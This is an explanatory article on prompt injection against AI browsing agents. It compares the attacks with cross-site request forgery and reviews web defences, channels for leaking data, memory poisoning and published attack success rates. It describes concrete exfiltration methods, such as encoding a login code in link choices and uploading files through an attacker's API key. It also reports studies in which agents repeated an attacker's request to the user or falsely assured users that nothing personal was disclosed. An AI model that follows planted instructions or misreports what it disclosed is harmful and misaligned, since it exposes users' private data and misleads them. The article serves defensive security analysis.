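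At MetaFilter, the attacker wouldn't even know whose account had changed. Zeller and Felten got around this by forging a second request that added the attacker to the user's contacts. Their attack on the New York Times website did obtain private data, but only because the site had a feature that sent it. "Email This" let readers send an article to anyone, and the message included the reader's email address. A hostile page could forge a request with the attacker as the recipient, and the attacker would learn who was visiting the page.

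A hijacked agent doesn't need a website with such a feature. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a document contained instructions for an agent to open a page on a service where the user was logged in, find the user's name in the greeting, and then open an address containing that name. The firm calls this "CSRF for the AI Era" and considers it functionally identical to CSRF. Both attacks reuse the user's cookies, but the comparison understates what the agent adds. A forged request could have loaded the greeting page, but the attacker's page couldn't have read the name on it.

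The agent can also respond to what it reads. In 70 of Hossen's attack runs, the server rejected any approval or registration that the user's task hadn't named. The agents sent 103 such requests because some of them tried again after a refusal. A CSRF script could also repeat a request, but it couldn't read the error page to learn that the first attempt had failed.

Attackers also need less technical knowledge. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that someone who manipulates a model's reasoning doesn't have to know the format of the request the model will send. The attacker can describe a goal, and the model works out which fields to fill in. The same text may therefore work on several websites, and may keep working after a redesign that would break a forged request.

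Another difference is that an agent reports back to its user. In 53 of the 70 runs with rejected requests, the injected note asked for approval of another company's access to the account, and the server blocked the approval every time. But in 49 of these 53 runs, the agent's final report told the user to approve the access as a next step, usually in the note's own words. A user who followed this advice would be giving the approval that the agent had failed to give.

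### Where the comparison breaks down

A browser sends a forged request because its rules require it to load images and submit forms, and it has no record of what the user is trying to do. An agent has the user's task in its context window, so it may notice when a page's instructions conflict with that task.

Hossen tested this with a task that authorized access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, while the request on the page was for Billing Workspace. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and declined in all 8 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the request for the wrong account in all 5 of its runs. The results also varied with how the injection was presented. On another version of the test pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a direct note in 10 of 10 runs, and the older GPT-5.4 did so in 4 of 10. When Hossen made the note less direct and moved it into small print, the counts fell to 4 for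 Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0 for GPT-5.4. These samples are small, but they show that the outcome isn't fixed the way it is for a browser.

The variability in models' responses helps defenders only up to a point, because an attacker can keep rewording a note until a model accepts it. Browsers' fixed rules also help defenders, since browser makers can block a whole class of forged requests by changing a rule.

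Hossen also tried something close to Tymshare's repair. An added instruction told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task, not text on a page, could authorize an approval. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. The operating system enforced the Tymshare compiler's choice of the customer's authority, whereas Hossen's instruction was only more text in the model's input, and the model could still follow the note instead. With the same instruction, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded on pages whose code marked the note as untrusted and whose approval screen used more familiar wording. The two sets of pages differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference lowered the success rate.

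The compiler had two distinct jobs, writing statistics and writing debugging output, and its programmers knew which authority each required. *Silent Egress* argues that with an agent, the uncertainty is about what the user intended. In Hossen's second scenario, for example, agents registered an outside address to receive billing events. The user had asked the agent to complete "any pending setup tasks" shown in a guide, and the guide contained the attacker's address. The user had told the agent to take instructions from the page, though surely not to let the page's author choose where the billing data went. Even a model that could perfectly separate the user's words from the page's would still have to work out how much the user had meant to delegate.

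### The argument that language models are "inherently confusable"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took up the comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns security professionals against treating prompt injection as a new form of a familiar problem.

The familiar problem is SQL injection. Many websites store data in databases that accept commands in a language called SQL. If a developer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database will run as part of the command. Parameterized queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never runs the text.

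David C argues that language models offer no comparable separation between instructions and data, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything in its context window. Labels and training make attacks harder, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. Filters for suspicious phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly. Hardy raised a similar objection to checking for the file name BILL.

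The article therefore recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C believes that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and the damage. They should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model has, and use ordinary software to limit the model's actions. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

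This argument rests on how current models work, and David C cautiously writes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. Hossen's results are consistent with it, since a plainly stated rule failed to protect one model in most runs. But the argument is only about the model. In the runs where the server refused unauthorized requests, none of them succeeded, even though the agents were just as confused as before. Tymshare's repair likewise didn't make the compiler better at recognizing suspicious file names.

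David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, after reading the Reddit comment, Comet's assistant could have done only what the comment's author could do, so it could not have opened the user's mailbox. But the rule would also prevent an agent from copying a delivery date from a shop's website into the user's calendar, because the shop isn't allowed to edit the calendar.

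## Do the defences against cross-site request forgery stop a hijacked agent?

Websites' defences against cross-site request forgery were designed for an older confused deputy, the browser, and most of them check whether a request came from the website's own pages. They can stop a hijacked agent that acts from the attacker's page, but not one that opens the real site, fills in the real form and submits it, which is how a browsing agent normally works.

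### Secret tokens

The most common server-side defence is the CSRF token, according to *When POST Becomes GET* (2026). When the bank's server sends the user a transfer form, it puts an unpredictable value in a hidden field. The browser returns this value with the form, and the server rejects any transfer that arrives without it. *Security Analysis of Web Applications Based on Gruyere* (2025) recommends a fresh value for each session and each form, with an expiry time.

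The attacker doesn't know the token, because it appears only in the bank's page, which a hostile page's script can't read. The defence in effect relies on the same-origin policy's strict limits on reading other sites' pages to make up for its weak limits on sending requests to them.

The same-origin policy doesn't stop a browsing agent from reading pages across sites. When the agent opens the transfer page, it gets the form with a valid token already in it. It types in the account number the attacker chose and clicks the button. The browser submits the hidden token with the other fields, so the attack works even if the token never appears in the model's input.

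### Checking where a request came from

A server can also check which page sent a request by reading the Referer header, which usually gives that page's address. In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) used an advertisement shown 283,945 times to measure how often this header was missing. On its website, Stanford Web Security Research, the team attributes the gaps mainly to networks that block the header for privacy, and says that the header is reliable enough over encrypted connections.

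The researchers proposed replacing the Referer header with the Origin header because it reveals the sender's origin but not the full address. The Referer header was missing from about 3 per cent of requests and the Origin header from less than 0.05 per cent, according to figures Fielding quoted in a mailing-list message, though Fielding wasn't sure the sample represented browsers in general. A server that rejected every request without a Referer header would therefore have locked out a fair number of honest users.

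Both headers would show the bank that a form was submitted from the recipe blog, even if an agent pressed the button. But when the agent submits the bank's own form, the Origin header correctly gives the bank's origin. It doesn't show that the account number came from a comment on a different site.

The same paper describes login CSRF, in which a forged request logs the user in to the attacker's account on an honest site. Barth and colleagues considered the Referer check particularly suitable against this attack. A hijacked agent could achieve the same result by typing the attacker's username and password into the site's real login page. The login request would then come from the site's own page, so it would pass the Referer check.

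### SameSite cookies

Tokens and header checks leave the decision to the server after the cookie has arrived. The SameSite attribute can keep the browser from sending the cookie at all. Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch Me If You Can*, describe its three settings:

- With None, the browser always sends the cookie.
- With Lax, the browser leaves the cookie off requests from other sites, except when the user moves to a new page in the tab, for instance by following a link.
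- With Strict, the browser sends the cookie only on requests from the same site and on direct navigations, such as when the user types an address.

Chrome began treating cookies without a SameSite attribute as Lax in early 2020. This default matters because most websites don't set the attribute explicitly. Bernardo and colleagues cite a study in which only about 19 per cent of sites had done so by March 2021.

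Under Lax, the requests from the image and the hidden form in the forged bank transfer would both arrive without the login cookie. Following a plain link to the transfer address would still send the cookie, because it produces a GET request in the main tab. Lax therefore protects the bank only if GET requests can't move money. About 10 per cent of state-changing operations on popular websites use GET, according to earlier research that Bernardo and colleagues cite. *When POST Becomes GET* adds that some servers accept a GET request for an action that their developers designed for POST, which can leave a site exposed without the developers noticing.

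The cookie standard by Bingler and colleagues allows another exception. Some login systems finish with a POST request from another site, so the standard includes a temporary, looser version of Lax that lets browsers send recently created cookies with such requests.

Defences against cross-site request forgery don't stop a hijacked agent that submits a bank's form from the bank's own page. The request stays within one site, so the browser attaches even `SameSite=Strict` cookies.

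### A followed link and a typed address

The difference between Lax and Strict does matter when the agent reaches the bank from another site. Suppose a comment tells the agent to visit the transfer address from the earlier example. If the agent clicks a link in the comment, the browser withholds the Strict cookie because the navigation started on another site. The bank then treats the agent as logged out and doesn't make the transfer.

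But an agent usually has a tool for opening an address, and can copy the address from the comment into it. If the browser treats this as though the user had typed the address, it sends the Strict cookie, even though the attacker wrote the address. On a site that wrongly lets GET requests change things, the agent could then make a traditional forged request succeed that the Strict setting would otherwise have blocked. This follows from the rules for cookies, but whether it happens in a given product depends on how the developers connected the agent to the browser.

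The Strict setting also tends to delay the agent rather than stop it. Bingler and colleagues considered a user who follows a hostile link, finds the page broken because the cookie is missing, and refreshes it. The browser still treats the reload as a request from another site, so it doesn't send the cookie. But clicking a link within the bank's own page makes a same-site request, which does include the cookie. An agent trying to finish a task may well click such a link.

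Because Strict cookies can make ordinary links from email seem broken, Bingler and colleagues suggest using two cookies. A Lax cookie lets the user view pages, and the server requires a Strict cookie before it changes anything. Once the agent is working inside the site, its requests carry both cookies.

### Fetch Metadata headers

With Fetch Metadata, the browser adds headers that describe how a request came about, which gives servers more information than the origin alone. Scripts on a page can't alter these headers. The motivating example in W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025) is a bank, which should never expect an image tag to generate a request to transfer all of someone's money.

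The most useful header here is Sec-Fetch-Site, which has four possible values. Three of them, "same-origin", "same-site" and "cross-site", describe how the page that made the request is related to the server that receives it. The fourth, "none", covers navigations the user started directly, through the address bar or a bookmark.

Under a common Fetch Metadata policy, the server rejects all cross-site requests except GET navigations. Bernardo and colleagues show formally that this stops every forged request that uses POST, PUT or DELETE, as long as the attacker doesn't control another address on the victim's site. When they scanned the million most popular sites in the summer of 2025, they detected a Fetch Metadata policy on only 0.23 per cent. Among the top thousand the share was 2.8 per cent, and nearly all the sites with a policy belonged to Google or Meta.

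When an agent submits the bank's form, the browser sets the Sec-Fetch-Site header to "same-origin" and the request passes the check. If the agent follows a link from the attacker's page, the value is "cross-site", but the common policy still allows GET navigations. If the agent opens the address with its own tool, the browser has to choose a value, and W3C's draft specification doesn't settle which. W3C admits that it hasn't clearly defined which navigations count as explicitly caused by the user, and it expects browsers to differ. The draft doesn't discuss AI agents.

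According to W3C, servers may trust "none" because no website controls the navigation and it in some way represents the user's direct intent. That reasoning suggests "cross-site" would be the accurate label when an injected comment supplied the address, since a website did control the navigation. But the browser receives only the address the model chose, so it can't tell whether the model took it from the user's request or from the comment.

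Some servers also reject requests marked "none". Bernardo and colleagues found 196 websites, mostly discussion forums, that reject both direct navigations and cross-site POST requests at some of their addresses. An agent could get around this as a person would, by starting on a page that accepts direct visits and clicking from there.

W3C suggests that a browser extension's requests could carry the Sec-Fetch-Site value "same-origin" if the extension has permission to access the site, and "cross-site" if it doesn't. Agents in extensions often have permission for every site, so this would seldom restrict them. W3C also suggests a distinctive Origin value for requests that an extension makes itself, which would at least let servers recognize them. If an agent submits a form by clicking in the page, the request wouldn't carry that value, because the page makes the request.

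### Framing restrictions

To prevent clickjacking, a website can forbid other sites to frame its pages by using the X-Frame-Options header or the frame-ancestors rule of its Content Security Policy, a list of restrictions sent with each page. Bernardo and colleagues found X-Frame-Options on about half of the million sites and frame-ancestors on 15 per cent. In their tests of the "same origin" setting of X-Frame-Options, Chromium, Safari and Firefox all checked the origin of every page in which the frame was nested, up to the one in the address bar.

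These rules don't apply when a hijacked agent opens the page in a separate tab, as in Hossen's test. They still offer some protection with agents that can read frames from other origins, such as Comet and Gemini in Chrome. If the mail site forbids framing, a hostile page can't load the inbox in a frame for the agent to read.

The table compares three ways for an agent to reach the bank. In the first two, the URL contains all the details of the transfer. In the third, the agent opens the bank's form and submits it with POST.

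| Defence | Agent follows a link on the attacker's page | Agent opens the address as if the user had typed it | Agent submits the bank's own form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret token | Rejected if the server requires a token | Rejected if the server requires a token | Accepted |
| Origin or Referer check | Referer gives the attacker's page, unless something removes it | Neither header is present, so the server must decide | Accepted |
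| SameSite=Lax | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Cookie sent |
| SameSite=Strict | Cookie withheld | Cookie sent | Cookie sent |
| Fetch Metadata | "cross-site", but the common policy allows it | "none", which the common policy allows | "same-origin", accepted |
| Framing restrictions | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Device-bound sessions

Device-bound session credentials address a different attack, the theft of the cookie itself. As Bingler and colleagues point out, encrypting a cookie's contents doesn't prevent someone from copying it into another browser and using it there. With a device-bound session, the browser creates a secret key when the user logs in and keeps it on the device, ideally in protected hardware. The server then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must prove that it holds the key to get new ones. A thief who copies a cookie can use it only until it expires.

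A hijacked agent in the user's browser doesn't need to copy anything, because it works on the device that holds the key and the browser renews the cookies for it as it would for the user. Shapira and colleagues note that such agents can also log in to sites with the browser's autofill, even though they can't read the stored passwords directly. So an expired session may not stop them either.

The attack on Comet would have got past device binding in another way. The attacker could have used the stolen one-time code to log in from their own computer, and the server would have bound the new session to that computer.

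### When the assistant is the target

CSRF is still relevant because an AI assistant is itself a website with a login. In October 2025 the browser security company LayerX reported that attackers could use CSRF to write to ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores details about users and reuses them in later chats. If a logged-in user clicks a link to a malicious page, that page can forge a request that saves the attacker's instructions as a memory. The next time the user sends ChatGPT a prompt, the model receives those instructions with it.

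In LayerX's demonstration, a user asks ChatGPT to write a program, and the tainted memory causes it to include a line that fetches code from the attacker's server. LayerX calls this remote code execution, though in this example the user's computer is at risk only if the user runs the program. ChatGPT showed a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss.

Unlike a forged transfer, which is over once the bank has processed it, a forged memory can influence many later conversations. It carries over to other browsers and devices and remains until the user deletes it in the settings, according to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025). Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, analyse the same kind of attack as a constructed scenario and point out that the model doesn't have to read a malicious prompt when the forged request arrives. A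 filter that inspects the pages an agent reads could therefore miss the attack.

The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX thought it especially dangerous in Atlas, OpenAI's browser at the time, because Atlas logged users in to ChatGPT by default and blocked few malicious pages. In LayerX's test, Atlas let through 97 of 103 malicious pages (94 per cent), compared with 53 per cent for Chrome and 47 per cent for Edge. LayerX claimed that Atlas users were up to 90 per cent more vulnerable, a figure that seems to come from comparing the pages blocked. Measured by the pages let through, they were roughly twice as exposed. LayerX sells browser security, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison.

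The standard defences suit this attack. The forged request starts on the attacker's page, so a token or an Origin check should expose it, and the browser would not attach a Lax cookie if the request used POST. LayerX withheld the technical details, so it is impossible to tell which protection was missing or how the request got past it. LayerX said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI, which doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

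A year later, the security firm Parameter Labs got around these defences by running a script inside ChatGPT's own origin, as Willison (2026) summarizes in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*. ChatGPT displays small web apps in frames that are supposed to be isolated from the rest of the page. Code in one of these frames could send the surrounding page a message that made it insert the attacker's HTML, and a few steps later the attacker's script was running as part of ChatGPT. The script could steal private data from anyone who opened a shared link while signed in, or act for them. Its requests came from ChatGPT's own page, so they would have passed a token or Origin check, as a hijacked agent's requests do. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 bounty.

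## How can data leave one site for another through the agent?

Leaking private data requires reading it and sending it somewhere an outsider can see it. The same-origin policy mainly restricts reading. This works well enough for scripts, because a script that can't read the inbox can't send its contents. But an agent reads the inbox whenever its user asks about email. It could then leak what it read through any ordinary way of sending data from a browser, such as following a link or posting a comment.

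### What the agent can read

An agent in a logged-in session can read account balances, orders and messages by opening the right pages. It may also see more of a single page than the page's own code can. Web pages often contain frames from other origins, such as advertisements or payment forms. The browser draws them all into one picture, and a screenshot gives the model that picture with no record of which origin supplied which part.

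Atlas in its agent mode, Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Claude's extension could all read such frames. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also tested whether these four agents could read text inside a frame that a user would have to scroll to see. Comet and Gemini could, so they apparently received the frame's text and not just an image of it. Atlas and Claude couldn't when the frame came from another origin, which suggests that they saw it only in screenshots. But both could report what a user had typed into a password field, which a screenshot shows as dots, so they must have had another way to read the outer page.

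Framing restrictions and limits on cookies make it hard for a hostile page to load a user's private page in a frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore worry more about the reverse, in which a malicious advertisement gets the agent to read the page around it. They made both attacks work in Atlas. In their basic design, the agent summarizes everything it sees, including the other origin's text, and types the summary into the attacker's form, which then submits itself. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a full prompt injection.

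### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. They correspond to the three steps of the theft in Comet, but Willison's reasoning doesn't depend on a bug in any one product. As long as no one can reliably stop models from following injected instructions, the safe course is to withhold at least one of the three capabilities from the agent.

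A browsing agent in a logged-in session usually has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The private data comes from the user's accounts. The untrusted content could be on almost any page, including the user's own mailbox, since anyone can send an email. Opening a page also communicates externally, because the browser sends the requested address to the server. An agent can therefore use a single tool for opening addresses to read the user's mail, read the attacker's instructions and send data back to the attacker. A browser's developer can't prevent this by leaving out web access, as the developer of an email assistant could.

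Taking away the logins removes most of the private data, though the assistant still has the user's request and anything it remembers. Willison argues in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that taking away external communication is generally the easiest option, and companies have fixed most of the leaks that researchers reported to them this way. But Willison also calls the possible ways of sending data "almost limitless", and in 2025 and 2026 researchers often found another after companies closed one.

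The trifecta is a test only for data theft, so an agent that passes it may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks attacks into their components, points out that an attack meant to destroy data doesn't need a way to send anything back.

### The ways out

The table lists the main channels through which an agent can send data and the usual control on each. Many of the documented leaks involved email assistants and coding tools, but a browsing agent can generally use the same channels because it can open the same services.

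| Channel | Usual control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text typed into forms, posts and comments | The agent asks the user before submitting | Users who approve without reading, and forms that submit themselves |
| Data placed in a web address | A list of permitted sites, or of addresses already known to be public | Redirects, and data encoded in the choice between permitted addresses |
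| Images and links in the agent's answer | A list of permitted image hosts, and warnings on links | Permitted hosts that record requests, and apps that preview links |
| Messages from the user's own accounts | Approval before the agent writes to other people | Messages to the user that load outside images |
| Uploaded files | A list of permitted sites | An attacker's account on a permitted site |
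| Memory and chat history | Rules about what the assistant may store | False facts, and true ones that a later website can draw out |

### Typed text

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure leaks that occur when an agent types private data into another site. In each run, the agent first did a task on a page with private data, such as a pharmacy or airline account. It then visited a page on another origin, where an attacker had planted instructions to write that data into a comment or form. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent typed exactly what the attacker had asked for.

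How often the agents leaked data depended heavily on the type of destination. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running on GPT-5.4, leaked data to imitation Reddit pages in 3 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on which kind of account it had just visited. When a second model refined the attacker's wording over repeated attempts, the rate rose to between 31 and 73 per cent. On imitation Google Forms, even the unrefined attack succeeded every time for nine of the ten kinds of account, and in 81 per cent of runs for the tenth. Atlas leaked data into the forms in 29 of 30 runs. The attacker controls everything on such a form, and a question about the user's booking probably looks to the agent like part of the task, since forms exist to collect answers.

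Wang and colleagues also measured the leak that can happen without an attacker, when the agent types a summary into a page that contains a private frame from another origin. BrowserOS copied the private data every time with all three models tested. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no injected text. The agent seems to have mistaken the frame for part of the page, as a person might.

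The main safeguard against leaks through typed text is to ask the user before the agent submits anything. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research that found people didn't reliably notice security warnings and became less careful when they were often asked for permission. To catch a leak, the user would also have to recognize, for example, a stray booking number in an otherwise sensible comment.

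### Web addresses

An agent can also leak data without typing into a page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain private data as well as a destination. Websites routinely log the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker can read the data in their own site's log. The user may not notice, because the agent can make the request in the background when it loads an image or previews a link.

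In October 2025, Brave's researchers demonstrated this on Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent. The user asked the agent only to open a page. Following instructions on that page, the agent went to Gmail, read the subject line of a recent email and opened an address on the researchers' site with the subject line in it. ChatGPT's research agent, Deep Research, had a similar flaw, called ShadowLeak. Instructions in white text in an email told the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and send them to a page described as a public employee lookup. According to the researchers Nakibly and Babo, quoted by The Record, the email also used several tricks to keep the agent from refusing to send personal details to an unfamiliar address. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

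A list of permitted sites prevents leaks only if an attacker can't use any site on it to collect or forward data. Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted its browser to such a list, but the default list included a service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. OpenAI also notes that many reputable sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another site.

Trail of Bits leaked data using only well-known sites. In one test, the agent tried to open a non-existent subdomain of Wikipedia whose name contained the data. No page loaded, but the browser had already looked up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of hosts, and anyone who can watch unencrypted DNS traffic can read the lookup. In another test, the agent searched Google for the data together with rare words. Google shows website owners which searches their pages appeared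 in, so an attacker with a page about those words could find the data among those searches.

OpenAI tries to prevent leaks by checking the exact address the agent wants to fetch instead of the site. Its crawler collects public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already found an address, that address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, so the agent may fetch it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI claims protection only against quiet leaks through the address itself.

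This control suits an assistant that looks things up on the public web better than an agent that works in the user's accounts. Public crawlers are unlikely to have seen the address of the page for a user's own order or insurance claim, so applying the control to such pages would produce a warning at nearly every step.

### Images and links in the answer

The agent's reply can leak data too. Many assistants can include images in their answers, and the app displays an image by requesting it from whatever address the model gives. If an attacker gets the model to put private data in that address, the app sends the data when it shows the answer, without a click from the user.

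Developers usually defend against this with a content security policy that lists the hosts from which images may load. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that the email assistant Superhuman AI could leak the contents of dozens of messages despite such a list. The list included Google's document service, which also hosts Google Forms, and a Google Form can record data that arrives in an image request. Salesforce's list for its agents still included a domain that the company had let expire. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received customers' details in their server logs. Superhuman and Salesforce both fixed the problem. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, used a permitted Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web pages. Microsoft's servers passed the request on to the attacker, according to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*.

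A link is safer than an image because the user normally has to click it. But messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram may fetch a linked page to show a preview. PromptArmor warns that when people talk to an agent through one of these apps, fetching the preview can send the data before anyone clicks.

### Messages and uploads

An agent that can use someone's accounts can also send that person's data to an attacker in a message. Trail of Bits sent a user a malicious Instagram message and waited for the user to ask for a summary. The agent then collected the names of contacts or snippets of other messages, and could send them back through Instagram chat if it had a tool for using the page.

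Requiring the user's approval before the agent sends anything to another person is a natural control, but data can still leak through messages the agent sends to the user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside addresses. When the user opened such an email, loading the images sent the data to the attacker. Willison noted in May 2026 that this data could include download links for the user's files that worked without a login.

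Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a list of domains, including the one for Anthropic's own developer API. PromptArmor's injected instructions contained an attacker's API key, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Oasis Security describes the same route out of Claude's chat service. *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, suggests allowing connections only to the logged-in user's account, since the domain alone doesn't show who will receive the file. That is feasible when one company runs both the agent and the destination, but it would be much harder for a browser to enforce on every file-sharing site.

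### A six-digit code in five clicks

Even if an agent can open only addresses that already exist, its choice among them can carry information. A choice among n links carries up to log₂ n bits. If an attacker's page has 16 links, numbered 0 to 15, each choice reveals 4 bits. Five choices are enough to distinguish all one million six-digit codes, because 16⁵ is 1,048,576.

Suppose the agent has read the login code 271828 in the user's mailbox. Written in base 16, the number is:

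271,828 = 4 × 16⁴ + 2 × 16³ + 5 × 16² + 13 × 16 + 4

The agent opens links 4, 2, 5, 13 and 4, in that order. The attacker's log shows five visits to ordinary pages, and the attacker can reconstruct the code from them. None of the addresses contains the code, so a filter that looks for six-digit numbers in outgoing requests would find nothing. With ten links, one for each digit, the model would need no arithmetic, but it would have to make six visits instead of five.

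OpenAI acknowledges this kind of leak in its paper on the index, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. A large website probably already has 36 indexed pages that could stand for the letters and digits. The post suggests storing each page for a while, or not letting the agent open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would hide the second visit to link 4 in the example above, so the attacker would see only four visits and have to guess the rest.

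An attacker can avoid repeated addresses by making each link lead to a page of new links. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had used nested links of this kind against Claude. Claude's tool for fetching pages opened only addresses that the user had entered, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. A browsing agent can hardly work under that restriction because browsing consists mostly of following links.

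An agent's choices on one site may reveal what it read on another, even if no one has planted instructions. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tasks in a row on different websites and told them not to reveal the user's accounts or personal details to any site. In one case, the agent first read a trade union's list of members, which included the user. It then had to register the user for a community event, either through one of several organizations, including the union, or without naming one. Agents that had read the list registered through the union in 90.3 per cent of sessions, and the event's website could see this choice in its log.

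Across 20 such scenarios and six models, the agents picked the option that matched the user's secret in 61.1 per cent of sessions. When the user had a different secret, they picked that same option in only 1.2 per cent of sessions, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. Some agents had written in their notes that they must not share the information, and 56.7 per cent of these still disclosed it. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

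The rates depended heavily on the type of secret. Agents often revealed the user's occupation or subscription plan but seldom their bank or health provider. The agents may have treated naming a bank as disclosure, but opening the help page for the user's plan as part of doing the task well. Many users would want that page if they hadn't asked for privacy. The websites were simple imitations, and the agents kept the full history of both tasks, so the rates could differ in products that discard more of that history between sites.

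These leaks don't depend on hostile content, so they fall outside Willison's trifecta and a better defence against prompt injection wouldn't prevent them. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents prefer the general option when it completes the task equally well, and carry less information from one task to the next.

### Leaks that wait for a later session

The risk can remain after the user closes the tab, because many assistants keep a memory or a history of past chats. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had several agents read test pages about the animals that a fictional Alice liked. Near the end of the experiments, they asked Comet to list all the animals, and it named seven from past conversations and pages. Users may welcome this feature, but it also means that data from one origin can be available while the agent is working on another, perhaps weeks later.

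Memory doesn't send data out by itself, so a theft still needs one of the other channels, but memory lets an attacker plant an instruction in one session and collect data in the next. The attacker can plant it through a forged request, as LayerX showed, or through text that the assistant reads. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT that could keep leaking every conversation after a single successful injection. ChatGPT read the attacker's rules from its memory at the start of each new chat, as eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains. ChatGPT was already prevented from adding data to the end of a web address, so the attack used ready-made addresses that each stood for one letter or digit.

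Anthropic's instructions forbid Claude to store sensitive data, such as passwords, or verbatim commands in memory. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, the attacker tried to plant false information about the user. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed something suspicious in all ten attempts but still saved the false information in five. The rule against commands may make it harder to plant a standing instruction, but false information that looks ordinary can also mislead an agent later. Roesner and Kohlbrenner imagine a user who visits a fake bank site and much later asks the agent for the bank's phone number. Even if the agent recognized the site as fake during the visit, it may no longer be able to tell the fake number from the real one.

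Stored conversations can also leak without the model's involvement. Lee and colleagues showed that in every agentic browser and extension they studied, an attacker who had taken over the process that draws a hostile page could request data from the agent's storage, which could include past conversations and the keys for the user's AI service. This attack is harder than planting a comment because it requires a serious bug in the browser's own code. Site Isolation is meant to contain such a takeover, but here a single compromised page could expose what the agent had gathered from many sites.

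## How often do attacks on browsing agents succeed?

The lowest published success rates for attacks on browsing agents have fallen close to zero. AI companies report these rates in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported in 2026 that attacks on its Claude Opus 5 browser agents had succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. But in a test by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's Atlas leaked private data into another site's form in nearly every run. These results come from different models and different tests, and a success rate depends on what counts as a success, how hard the attacker tries and whether the attack has to cross from one site to another.

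### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browsers. In 2025, it tested its Claude for Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tried and combined many injection techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Its success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0 per cent for the model alone and 1.4 per cent with Anthropic's improved safeguards.

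Later figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives the results for browser use:

| Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in one of 148 cases. The other percentages also work out as whole numbers out of 148, so attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 119 cases without safeguards and 11 with them. In this test, switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview reduced successful attacks more than adding safeguards to Opus 4.6 did.

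It's harder to compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. The reported attack success rate was 80.41 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, but a harder test or a different way of counting is a more likely explanation than a model that became ten times easier to attack. Figures within one table are informative, but comparing figures from several years' announcements can suggest trends that aren't there.

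Opus 5 had no failures in the 129 scenarios, but its true failure rate could be above zero. An agent with a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 129 independent scenarios without a failure. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of what users will meet on the web. The Decoder describes the result as applying to Anthropic's own software, so it may not hold for Opus 5 in another company's browser.

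Anthropic released its next large model, Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it matched or improved on Fable 5 in all four kinds of environment Anthropic tested, including browsers.

### Tests that cover more than browsers

Most system cards also contain broader tests of prompt injection. These tests include agents that write code or call tools, so they are only indirect evidence about browsing agents, but they make it easier to compare companies.

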